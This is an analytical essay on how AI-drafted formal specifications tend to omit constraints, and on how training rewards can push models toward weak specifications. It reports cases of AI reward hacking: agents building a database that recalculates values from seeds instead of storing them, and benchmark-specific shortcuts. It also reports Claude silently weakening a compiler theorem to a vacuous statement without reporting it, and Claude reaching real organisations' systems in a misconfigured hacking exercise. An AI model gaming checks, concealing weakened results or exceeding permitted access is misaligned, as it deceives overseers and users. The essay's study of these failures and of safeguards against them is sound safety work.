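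The other, deeper mismatch is in a bound on an integral involving pressure, a step in showing that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how far apart the solutions are, while the Lean bound depends on two, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, but the Lean proof uses an easier special case together with another inequality. A likely reason is that a Lean proof can't cite a result that nobody has formalised, so an agent has an incentive to choose the proof that needs the fewest unformalised results.

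Someone who wants to know whether solutions can blow up needs only the formal theorem and its definitions, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's pressure bound in other work can't rely on the Lean check, because Lean checked a different bound. Anthropic expects formal proofs to appear routinely alongside write-ups for human readers, so such cases could become common.

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But their result concerns the hardest possible texts. Ordinary mathematical papers may be manageable, just as programmers can often tell that a particular program will stop.

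Models can help find mismatches. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two in just over three minutes, although the researchers had told it which lemma or bound to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation. The researchers say that checking such cases by hand is delicate and very time-consuming.

To extend the guarantee to the written argument, people would have to vet the intermediate statements as well as the final theorem, and confirm that the formal proof follows the same reasoning as the written one. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 29,500 intermediate theorems. The platform the agents used keeps an English description of each, but comparing them all with the Lean code would probably take longer than reading Wiles's 129 pages.

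## What do vetted sets of constraints tend to leave out?

Even comparing all 29,500 theorems with their English descriptions would show only whether each one was right, not whether any were missing.

A reviewer can establish soundness by checking each constraint on the list, because a set is sound exactly when each of its members is. To check completeness, the reviewer has to think of wrong results, which aren't on the list, and confirm that some constraint rejects each one. Because a missing constraint doesn't make any listed constraint wrong, a person can approve 50 constraints without a single mistake and still end up with a set that lets most wrong results through.

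Some sets of constraints are complete. Two constraints are enough for sorting, and Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. One rule, that the output is $(x + y) \bmod 256$, determines the correct answer for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. But it doesn't cover the circuit's speed, its power use or what happens when it overheats. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the list of requirements is complete for software in an open, changing world. Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in verified systems, which suggests that experts leave gaps too.

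### Fault trees

Psychologists studied how people read incomplete lists long before models drafted any. A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Participants estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch, such as the battery, the fuel system and, last, "all other problems". Some participants saw a pruned tree, without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism.

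People with the full tree put about 39% of failures under those three branches and 8% under "all other problems". People with the pruned tree should therefore have put about 47% there, but they put 14%. Professional mechanics, who certainly knew that ignition systems fail, put about 22% under "all other problems" when the right figure was 44%.

Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made the cause it represented seem more important. If constraints work the same way, a draft with six conditions about the order of a list and one about its contents will make the order look like the main concern.

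Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, took up the same underestimation and tested three explanations for it:

- *Availability*: the missing causes don't come to mind.
- *Ambiguity*: people are unsure where a missing cause belongs and count it under a branch that is still there.
- *Credibility*: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

The explanations call for different precautions in vetting. A warning that the draft may be incomplete could correct misplaced trust, but it won't bring a missing constraint to mind.

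Inspecting a requirements document is closer to approving a specification than estimating why cars fail is. Researchers on software inspection separate faults of *commission*, where the document contains something wrong, from faults of *omission*, where something is missing. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had graduate students look for both. Some students had no set method, some had a general checklist, and some had a "scenario", a procedure aimed at one class of fault such as missing functions. The checklist was no better than having no method. Students with scenarios found more faults, because they did better on their assigned class and no worse on the rest. This suggests that asking reviewers to "look for anything the program could change that it shouldn't" is more useful than asking them "is anything missing?"

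### What models write and what they avoid

If gaps fell at random, a second draft would fill many of them. There is some evidence that they don't.

Hillel Wayne (2026), in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, looked at what beginners publish when a model writes their specifications. Wayne teaches TLA+ and Alloy, two languages for describing a system so that a computer can search its possible states for violations. One of the examples is a project for sharing security data. Its Alloy file allows the import of a snapshot of data if the policy permits unsigned imports ($P$) or the snapshot is signed ($Q$):

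$$\text{canImport} := P \lor Q.$$

The model then wrote two properties to check:

$$\neg P \land \neg Q \Rightarrow \neg\text{canImport}, \qquad Q \Rightarrow \text{canImport}.$$

Both follow from the definition, so they hold whatever the rest of the system does. A reviewer would approve them, and their names, `UnsignedImportMustBeDenied` and `SignedImportMayBeAccepted`, sound like real security rules. Meanwhile the file gives each snapshot a "signed" flag and also a set of signatures, and no constraint connects the two. A snapshot with the flag set and no signatures at all would pass. (The file also didn't compile, so its owner had evidently never run the checks.)

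Wayne calls such properties "obvious". They fail when a programmer forgets a condition or an update, which makes them useful for a first look at a system. "Subtle" properties fail when two things happen at once, or when a mistake causes damage several steps later. Checking them provides most of the value of formal methods, but Wayne finds them missing from almost every model-written specification.

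The same essay contains an exception. Cheng Huang, an engineer, had a model write a specification for a storage system, and it included the subtle property that if event $i$ in the log reads version $v$ of a piece of data, then every earlier commit of that data has a version of at most $v$. This means that nobody reads stale data. But the system already had a complete specification in another language, and Huang is an expert, so the model may have had a lot of help.

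Instructions alone didn't always work. Wayne and a client tried to get Claude to write a good *liveness* property (something must eventually happen, such as every request getting an answer) or *action* property (a limit on how the system may change in one step, such as a version number never going down). Claude kept producing ordinary invariants instead. Wayne wasn't sure whether the cause was the training data or the difficulty of the properties.

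This is one practitioner's impression from March 2026, without a count to support it, and Wayne warned that it might be obsolete by June. Models have improved a great deal since then. The essay is better evidence of what a model writes for someone who doesn't know what to ask for than of what it can write.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Basic Specifications?*, tested whether models avoid the more difficult forms of expression. One of their examples is a C function that adds up the digits of a number. Basic constructs make it easy to write that the result is not negative. To write that the result *is* the sum of the digits, somebody first has to define that sum, for instance with

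$$\text{digitsum}(n) = (n \bmod 10) + \text{digitsum}(\lfloor n/10 \rfloor) \quad \text{for } n > 0, \qquad \text{digitsum}(0) = 0.$$

One study gave 49 C programs to six models, five times each, with prompts that in some runs required definitions and lemmas, or axioms. GPT-3.5-Turbo complied less than half the time and mostly used basic constructs instead. The stronger models usually complied. When they didn't, they tended to keep the definitions and leave out only the axioms, apparently because the program didn't need them. Leaving out unneeded axioms is reasonable, since axioms are assumed without proof.

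So a tendency to write only what is easy to express looks like a weakness of older models, at least on short programs. However, Chen and colleagues counted how many programs the verifier could prove, not how many wrong programs the specifications would reject. A strong model that leaves out whatever the proof doesn't need does well on the first measure but may do badly on the second.

The study also compared deleting failed candidates with having a model revise them. Deletion often discarded imprecise but useful information and left a weaker specification. With basic constructs, five of the models verified an average of 31.8 programs when the system deleted failures and 37.4 when a model revised them. A reviewer who sees only the surviving candidates won't know that a nearly correct constraint was deleted.

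### Easy to state, easy to approve

Some important requirements are hard to state, even for an expert. It is easy to require that decompressing compressed data returns the original, but a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged satisfies this. The specification can't also require every output to be shorter than its input, because there are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones, so no method can shorten every file and still tell them all apart. A correct requirement would have to define which files should shrink and by how much. So the list includes the round-trip property, which takes one line to state, but omits size reduction, which is the purpose of compression.

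People can cover part of such a gap by measuring instead of proving. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes how agents sped up a verified compression library in Lean. After each change, Lean checked that decompressing the compressed data still returned the original, while benchmarks measured the speed. In one benchmark, the library compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 for a Rust version. It also used more memory, which the proof doesn't limit.

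Drafting from code adds another bias, because the verifier rejects any constraint that the program ought to satisfy but doesn't.

Reviewers may narrow the set further by preferring constraints they can read. The VEIL team put most of its effort into making Claude's definitions readable, and a busier team might have dropped some of them instead. The evidence for this is thin, though. In experiments by Staats and colleagues and by Siu and colleagues, a constraint's length did little to explain whether people judged it correctly.

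### Common omissions

Vetted sets of constraints tend to leave out what must stay the same. Suppose Ann pays Ben £50. A model might propose that Ben's balance rises by 50 and that the total of all balances doesn't change. Both constraints are sound, but a program that takes the £50 from Carol satisfies them too. The missing constraint is that Ann's balance falls by 50 and only hers and Ben's change. The specification language in the Chen experiments has a clause, `assigns`, that lists everything a function may alter. For the digit sum, the right entry is "nothing". Without it, a function could return the correct sum, overwrite somebody's data and still satisfy the specification.

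Vetted sets of constraints tend to leave out behaviour over time. For example, "the customer pays the correct amount" may hold for each call to a payment function even if the software calls the function twice for one purchase. To rule out the second charge, a constraint has to refer to the history of calls.

**Limits on resources.** In one experiment in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to build a database with a memory budget of 8 GB. Their first working version filled all 8 GB with an index while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting the test. The person who wrote the requirements had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some room. After the team added a line about headroom, the same agent left about 15% free.

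Vetted constraints tend to leave out what to do when an assumption fails. A software contract, for example, doesn't specify what a function should do when its precondition is false. There was a similar gap in hacking exercises that Anthropic set for Claude. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the environment. In three of 141,006 runs, Claude reached real organisations' systems and carried on as though they were part of the exercise. One omission that Krentsel and colleagues identified was a requirement that the model stop when the environment contradicted what it had been told.

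**Vetted sets tend to leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down.** Krentsel and colleagues also describe an optimiser that had to balance the load among an AI model's *experts*, the parts that share the model's work. Nobody had required it to use every expert, and it improved its score by sending some of them no work.

### The database that didn't store data

The best-known omission of this kind comes from the same project as the memory budget. Liu and colleagues built Jitskit, a system in which AI agents plan, write, test and criticise a program over many rounds. They used it to write *key-value stores*, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents had to make each store as fast as possible while ensuring that it passed correctness tests.

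After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed rose about sixfold. A human reviewer was surprised, read the code, and found a random number generator in the part that was supposed to read data. The benchmark computes each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent had kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a test read it. The project's usual workload has 250 million values of 100 bytes, so this would replace 25 GB of data with 4 GB of seeds, which fits in memory. Every answer was correct, but the store would have been useless to anyone with their own data.

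Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, points out that the requirements never explicitly told the agent to store what users supplied. Krentsel and colleagues, most of whom worked on Jitskit, write that few people would think to state this requirement, and add, "certainly we didn't!"

It is debatable how much of this was a missing requirement. The agents had to return the last value written. Proving that they did so for every possible value would have ruled out the trick, because a seed can't reproduce arbitrary data, but the tests checked only values that the agents could recompute. The case is therefore a good argument for constraints that cover all inputs, and weaker evidence against formal specifications than it first appears.

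A proof doesn't close every gap of this kind, however. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a database engine that AI agents wrote and formally verified. Its creators report speeds 22 to 61 times those of two established engines on TPC-H, a standard benchmark. Most of the gain comes from structures that the agents designed for individual benchmark queries and that the engine builds before the clock starts. A plainer version is still about three times as fast, but there the agents had hard-coded the way the benchmark numbers its records. Order numbers run from 1 to 7, then from 32 to 39, then from 64 to 71, so the engine can calculate where order $k$ is without searching:

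$$\text{row} = 8\lfloor k/32 \rfloor + (k \bmod 32) - 1.$$

The code checks that the data fit this pattern, so the shortcut need not produce wrong answers and the proof can remain valid. But nobody had specified that the engine should also be fast on a real company's orders.

Krentsel and colleagues think requirements like these stay unwritten partly because people, like EvalGen's users, find out what they want only when they see results. A company may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out a four-figure one. Human programmers fill many of these gaps with common sense about what a database is for. An agent that tries hundreds of designs against a fixed set of tests is much more likely to find a gap, and to exploit it if doing so makes the program faster.

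### When the proposer and the reviewer miss the same thing

Suppose that a model fails to propose 20% of the constraints a job needs, and that a reviewer fails to think of 30% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss a given constraint with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06.$$

The share of constraints that both the model and the reviewer miss is 20% multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate *on the constraints that the model left out*, so it is 20% if the reviewer overlooks all of them. That miss rate could well exceed 30%, since the reviewer may have learnt from the same textbooks as the model and share its habits. And if people read specifications as they read fault trees, the draft makes the missing items harder to notice.

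The last column of this table shows the chance that the set is complete when a job needs ten constraints, assuming that missing one doesn't change the chance of missing another. All the figures are invented.

| Reviewer's miss rate on what the model left out | Both miss a given constraint | Chance that nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 6% | 54% |
| 70% | 14% | 22% |
| 100% (same blind spots) | 20% | 11% |

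To find out which row applies, someone would have to remove constraints from good specifications, as Fischhoff and colleagues pruned their trees, and count how many the reviewers restore. The overall miss rates of the model and the reviewer would not show this.

### Finding what nobody proposed

Mutants expose a gap only if somebody has thought of the right kind of mutant, as the common-elements example showed. Changing a plus to a minus in a key-value store will not produce a store that recalculates its data. Mutants of a program's output can't reveal a missing limit on memory, because the output is the same whether or not the program stays within that limit.

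Adding proposers helps only as far as their errors differ. If three models each miss 20% of the constraints independently, all three miss the same constraint only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each model's misses are constraints that no model thinks of, three models together still miss about 10%. Thirty models would also miss about 10%, and the reviewer would have many more candidates to read. Krentsel and colleagues argue from principle, without measuring it, that adding AI reviewers has the same limit, because reviewers with the same incomplete documents start from the same premises. If so, proposers with different material, such as one with the code and another with users' complaints, would help more than several copies of the same setup.

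Comparing programs, as TiCoder does, can also expose a missing constraint. If two programs satisfy every approved constraint but give different results for some input, either both results are acceptable or a constraint is missing, and a person can usually tell which. This works only if the programs are tested on an input where they differ. For example, a real key-value store and one that recalculates its values agree on every value in the benchmark, but differ when a test writes a random value.

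Jitskit looks for gaps in the tests by examining the programs themselves. Every few rounds, an auditor agent reads the current code alongside the requirements, looks for behaviour that passes the tests but violates their intent, and writes new tests to forbid it. This is a good way to find omissions, because optimising a program for speed is in effect already a search for them. Liu and colleagues also recommend using random values that the agents can't predict, and restarting the store to see whether the data survive.

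It is hard to tell how well the auditor works. Claude Code without the rest of Jitskit cheated on several workloads, for instance by cutting values short to fit a fixed space or postponing work until the timer stopped. But it lacked Jitskit's planner and critic as well as the auditor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the auditor's contribution. There is no count of the gaps the auditor missed, and a person caught the sixfold speed-up.

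An auditor also can't always decide what counts as a gap. In another run, the agents found that the keys in the test data were consecutive whole numbers, so they used each key directly as a position in memory. With other kinds of key, such a store would silently return wrong data. Liu and colleagues regard this as cheating unless users will only have keys like those in the test data, in which case they regard it as legitimate specialisation. Only somebody who knows the users can say which keys they will have, and that answer then belongs in the requirements.

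Given the fault-tree results, reviewers could take an easier precaution and write down the constraints they expect before they see the model's draft, then compare the two lists. This keeps the draft from influencing their own ideas, but it uses up some of the time the draft was supposed to save. Nobody seems to have tested this on specifications.

Some omissions will appear only in use. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend releasing software in stages: first on recorded traffic, then alongside the live system without affecting anyone, then to a small group of users. When something goes wrong, the team should correct the requirements as well as the program, so that the next version can't repeat the error. Staged release works best when mistakes are frequent enough to appear in a small trial and easy to undo. Software monitors can check for violations after release, but a monitor that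 a model derives from the approved requirements may have the same gaps. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want operators to add measurements from independent sources.

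## What changes when the proposer is the system the constraints will bind?

When Jitskit's agents built a database that stored no data, they exploited a gap that people had accidentally left in the requirements. If the agents had also written the requirements, and training had rewarded them for meeting those requirements, leaving the gap would have raised their score. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever raised its score, so it can teach a model to write weak constraints even if the model never intends to deceive anyone.

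Omitting a constraint is also the safest way for the model to make its task easier. The model has less to satisfy, and an omission, unlike a false constraint, doesn't make correct programs fail or show the reviewer anything untrue. If the reward also depends on the reviewer's approval, training favours lists of constraints that look thorough but are easy to satisfy.

### Choosing between a strong and a weak specification

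In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs, and their reward scheme shows how the incentive works. The reward is 0.05 if an attempt contains readable Dafny code, rises to 0.20 if the code compiles, and rises to 0.50 if the program verifies. A verified attempt receives up to 0.50 more, depending on the share of known wrong outputs that its specification rejects.

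One of their examples is a program that returns the largest number in a list of natural numbers, or −1 if the list is empty. Consider three specifications for it:

- Minimal: the result is at least −1.
- Weak: if the list isn't empty, the result is at least as large as every element.
- Strong: the result is at least as large as every element and, if the list isn't empty, is one of them.

For the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the known wrong outputs are 3, 14 (the sum) and 100. For the empty list, the known wrong output is 99. The minimal specification accepts all four, the weak one rejects only the 3, and the strong one rejects everything except the 99. If a proof succeeds with probability $p$ and the specification rejects a share $s$ of the wrong outputs, the expected reward is

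$$0.20 + p\,(0.30 + 0.50\,s).$$

The success rates in this table are invented:

| Specification | Chance that the proof succeeds | Wrong outputs rejected | Expected reward for verification alone | Expected reward with the wrong outputs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 100% | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak | 90% | 1 of 4 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Strong | 70% | 3 of 4 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

If the reward depends only on verification, the model does best by specifying almost nothing. If the reward also counts the wrong outputs, the strong specification scores higher, but only if the model can finish the harder proof often enough. If its success rate on that proof falls to 50%, the expected reward drops to 0.54 and the weak specification scores higher again. A model that is bad at proofs therefore has more reason to write weak specifications.

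In SpecRL the program is fixed. A model that also wrote the program could exploit the weak specification, for example by submitting a program that adds up the list. This program would pass verification, because the sum of some natural numbers is never smaller than any one of them.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect by training a small model without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs. The share it rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. A separate rule that gave zero to vacuous specifications, such as `ensures true`, may have kept the drop from being larger. They added this rule because a vacuous specification that verifies would otherwise earn 0.50, while a serious attempt whose proof fails earns 0.20. A rule of this kind might miss the minimal specification above, which isn't vacuous because it excludes −2.

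### Rewarding a model for meeting weak contracts

A model can also learn to exploit weak specifications that it didn't write. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming problems that earlier work had translated into Dafny. For each problem, the model had to write the body of a function whose contract was given. The reward was 1 if the program verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if the contract had changed or the code used a known trick for skipping the proof.

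The average reward on separate test problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but this may overstate how much the model learned. The training logs included the model's answers to five of those problems, and some of these showed what the thesis calls *specification hacking*. The contract for a problem about packing cowbells into boxes required only a result of at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. The verifier was right to accept it. The contract for another problem, about the area of a farm, contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function. The second case is less worrying because the answer is correct, although the model learns little from it.

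Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts, but other evidence suggests that weak contracts are common enough to matter. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which supplied the problems in the thesis, reports that in a sample of successful solutions inspected by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. To address this, the thesis used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate all 2,334 Dafny problems in the benchmark for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, and only 1,149 passed.

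### Self-play

*Self-play*, in which a model trains on problems that a model has invented, is the closest existing arrangement to an AI system writing its own constraints and then satisfying them.

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built such a system for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. A proposer writes specifications, and a solver makes ten attempts at a program for each one. The solver then trains on the programs that verify. The proposer sees twelve earlier specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded:

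| Label | Share of attempts that verified |
|---|---|
| Easy | 80% or more |
| Medium | 20% to just under 80% |
| Hard | Above 0 but under 20% |
| Impossible | 0 |

It then has to write equal numbers of new specifications at each level. After several rounds, the solver succeeded on its first attempt at 65.6% of a set of problems translated from Dafny. With similar training but no new problems, it succeeded on 34.5%.

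The main protection against trivial specifications is that the proposer is never trained, so training never rewards it for writing easy ones. The labels and quotas also push it towards harder problems, but only loosely. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at the specifications meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard. Removing the labels lowered the solver's average results by 5.6%, and always showing the proposer the same examples lowered them by 10.6%. Checking the solutions mattered much more, since the solver's average success rate fell from 43.3% to 27.9% when it trained on all its programs, verified or not.

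Other systems do train the proposer, and it then learns to exploit its reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that in long training runs on theorem proving in Lean, proposers end up posing artificially complex problems that teach the solver nothing. The remedy is to have the same model act as a "guide" that scores each problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to problems the solver can't yet solve. With the guide, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, start from the same failure and suggest that the proposer instead try to make its theorems as diverse as possible.

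These proposers drifted towards complexity rather than triviality because their job was to give the solver useful practice. A proposer rewarded when the constraints pass has an incentive to make them trivial. The specifications in self-play are also only exercises, so a weak one wastes some training, but nobody relies on it to decide whether a program is safe to use.

### Incapacity or incentive?

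Reviewers can't tell why a specification is weak just by reading it. The model may not have known what to require, or it may have learned in training that requiring less is rewarded.

Models don't seem to have a general tendency to write weak specifications when nothing rewards them for it. In the CLEVER audit, Sosso and colleagues compared models' specifications with the official ones in cases where the two differed because of an ambiguous description. In the first run, Claude's specification was stronger in 15 cases and weaker in 1, Kimi's was stronger in 22 and weaker in 7, and GPT-5.4's was stronger in 4 and weaker in 12. The official specifications tended to be loose, which partly explains the results for Claude and Kimi, but such a tendency would have shown up in all three models.

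Models do leave things out of specifications for real software. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, wrote formal specifications for 500 issues that users had reported in Python projects, then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. These are averages over three verifiers, except for the first row, which needs no verifier:

| What the model had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% |
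| A specification it wrote itself | 84.8% |
| A correct specification | 95.1% |

In a separate test, the model had to write a specification and a program that satisfied it. A panel of model auditors passed only 56% of the specifications. Only 3.9% accepted a buggy version of a function they covered, but 42.5% failed to cover everything the issue required. This was often because a fix involved several functions and the model had specified only some of them.

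This looks as if the model wasn't able to do better, since the reports are vague and the projects are large. But the model had to satisfy the specification it wrote, and leaving out a function is the easiest way to make that simpler. The published rates imply that about 57% of its specifications failed the audit when it also had to submit a working fix, compared with 44% when it didn't. The difference could come from the extra work or from the incentive to write a specification that is easier to satisfy.

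A cleaner experiment would have the same model write specifications for the same tasks twice, once knowing that it would have to satisfy them and once knowing that another system would. None of these experiments did this.

The clearest case of a model weakening a statement to get past an obstacle comes from Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*. Claude Opus 4.6 spent about 96 hours proving in Rocq that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Part of the task was to show that a program which runs forever still does so after compilation. The usual method gives each program a budget of steps and proves that if the original runs out after $f$ steps, the compiled version also runs out with some budget $f'$, where

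$$f' \ge f.$$

This fails because a program can take fewer steps after compilation. One tiny program goes from three steps to two. Claude removed the requirement that $f' \ge f$ and set $f'$ to zero. Any program runs out of a budget of zero steps, so the remaining statement was true but worthless.

Claude didn't report the change, and Paraskevopoulou discovered it later, while Claude was proving the main theorem. Claude understood the problem, since it also produced a counterexample and a clear comment explaining why the method fails. The original statement was false under those definitions, so Claude couldn't prove it, but it could have said so. One would expect this from a model rewarded in training for finished proofs, although a single case can't establish the cause. Dalal's team saw no such shortcuts on VEIL, but they had told Claude not to change any statement.

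Deliberate cheating also appears to be the less common problem in ordinary coding. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' programs on tests the agents can use and on held-out tests. Exploits were rare, though one program passed 97% of the tests its agent could use and none of the held-out tests. Far more often, features worked alone but failed in combination. For example, agents wrote separate code for each part of a database query, and the parts didn't pass on information that other parts needed.

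### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some ambitious plans for making powerful AI safe depend on vetted specifications. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose an approach with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

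The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme under Dalrymple in 2024 to pursue this idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's current director, writes that it originally aimed in part to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", which would let through only what it could verify.

The programme has since dropped that aim. ARIA said in November 2025 that it was ending the competition for a team to develop the AI needed for the gatekeeper, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary progress to supply many of the same abilities soon (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme now builds open-source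 tools for teams of AI agents and funds eight cybersecurity projects, including one on containing AI agents.

Critics doubt both the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof covers only a model of the physical world, and that nobody can model something like human biology accurately enough to rule out the most serious threats. Mike Dodds, of the verification company Galois, has argued that most real systems have no specification to verify against, because nobody has worked out exactly what those systems should do.

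Ammann's plan offers partial answers to both. A specification can set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, so the model needn't predict exactly what will happen. The model can include uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, and monitors can check whether the real world still behaves as the model predicts. These measures make an inaccurate model less dangerous, but the calculated limit still depends on someone having included the right causes of harm. To address missing specifications, the programme is developing tools that help people work out and state what they want. One of its teams interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain while modelling how it works. This supports Dodds's point about how much is missing, but also suggests that the gap can be narrowed in a limited field.

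Under the plan, people and AI systems also write world models and specifications together, which could bring the proposer's incentive into the gatekeeper. Suppose a specification limits the chance of a blackout to 1 in 10,000, and an AI system that will manage the grid helps write the world model. If the system leaves out the effect of frost on gas supplies, its plans will look safer than they are, even though every proof about them is valid. Ammann writes that as proofs become cheaper, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and wants tools that show auditors the edge cases and hidden assumptions.

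Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, makes a related criticism of verified software. When a proof took experts years, readers could assume the property wasn't trivial, since proving a trivial one would have wasted the experts' time and hurt their reputations. Now that a model can produce the proof, the existence of a proof is no longer evidence that the property is worth proving. Keles proposes that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state the proved properties and the proof's assumptions.

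### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Fixing the constraints before work starts prevents the kind of change Claude made to the compiler theorem. In the experiments for *TLA-Verus* (2026), a program compares each submitted proof with the original task and rejects it if any contract, definition or executable code has changed. Another check looks for commands that accept a claim without proof, even if the agent has imported `admit` under the name `shh`. These checks take little computation and don't depend on a model's judgement.

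But the contracts in the cowbell experiment were also locked, and the model still learned to exploit the weak ones. A lock also doesn't help if the model that drafts the constraints has information that it will have to satisfy them, since it can write weak ones before anyone locks them. People, like EvalGen's users, may need to amend locked constraints after seeing some outputs, but the model shouldn't be able to.

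Rewarding a proposer for rejecting known wrong answers has the best experimental support. On 232 Dafny programs that weren't used in training, Huang and colleagues' method raised the share of wrong outputs that a 7-billion-parameter model rejected from 18.2% to 24.3%. It also nearly doubled the share of programs that verified, to 10.4%. An alternative method, which gave the full reward to any specification at least as strong as an existing one, slightly lowered the share of wrong outputs rejected.

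A program that searches a list for an item with a given name shows why. The existing specification covered only the answer "found", so it rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The rival method's specification also required the answer "found" when the item came first in the list, and rejected 5. Because that specification already beat the existing one, the rival method would have given no reward for improving it further. The new method kept rewarding improvement until the specification covered every position and rejected all 8.

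But the proof requirement has to stay. When the researchers removed it from a smaller model's training, the model rejected more wrong outputs than ever, but fewer of its programs verified than before the training began. The method also assumes the existing program is correct and counts any output that differs from the program's as wrong. For a new program, someone would first have to know some of the correct outputs.

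Using a separate proposer is an obvious precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect. Claude resolved about ten percentage points more of the SWE-Proof issues with a supplied specification than with its own. However, the agent that wrote the supplied specifications had seen the correct fix and the tests, so the gain may have come from that extra information. A separate proposer also helps little if it is rewarded whenever the solver succeeds, because it has the same reason as the solver to weaken the specification. A second copy of the same model would probably overlook the same things.

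A second model that searches for omissions has done well in early use. When Ma and colleagues built SWE-Proof, auditors attacked each specification by trying to write an incorrect program that would still verify, and the verifier decided whether they had succeeded. The auditors' judgements of Claude's own specifications also correlated with whether Claude resolved the issue. Without seeing the fixes or the test results, they rejected 92% of the specifications from issues Claude failed to resolve and 51% of those from issues it resolved.

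*DafnyCert* (2026) extends this idea with certificates showing that a specification is weak, or that it allows at most one output for each input. Anyone can check a certificate by running Dafny, without trusting the tool that made it. A reviewer then only has to decide whether the weakness matters.

Auditors still need some idea of what the user wanted. While building SWE-Proof, they could compare each specification with a correct fix, but new work doesn't have a correct fix yet.

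An auditor can also become unreliable once it is part of the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that a model will eventually exploit any imperfect check if it trains against it for long enough, so the checks have to improve along with the model. If so, developers should keep some auditors out of training. A model that has trained against an auditor may have learned which omissions the auditor misses, so passing that auditor is weak evidence that nothing is missing.
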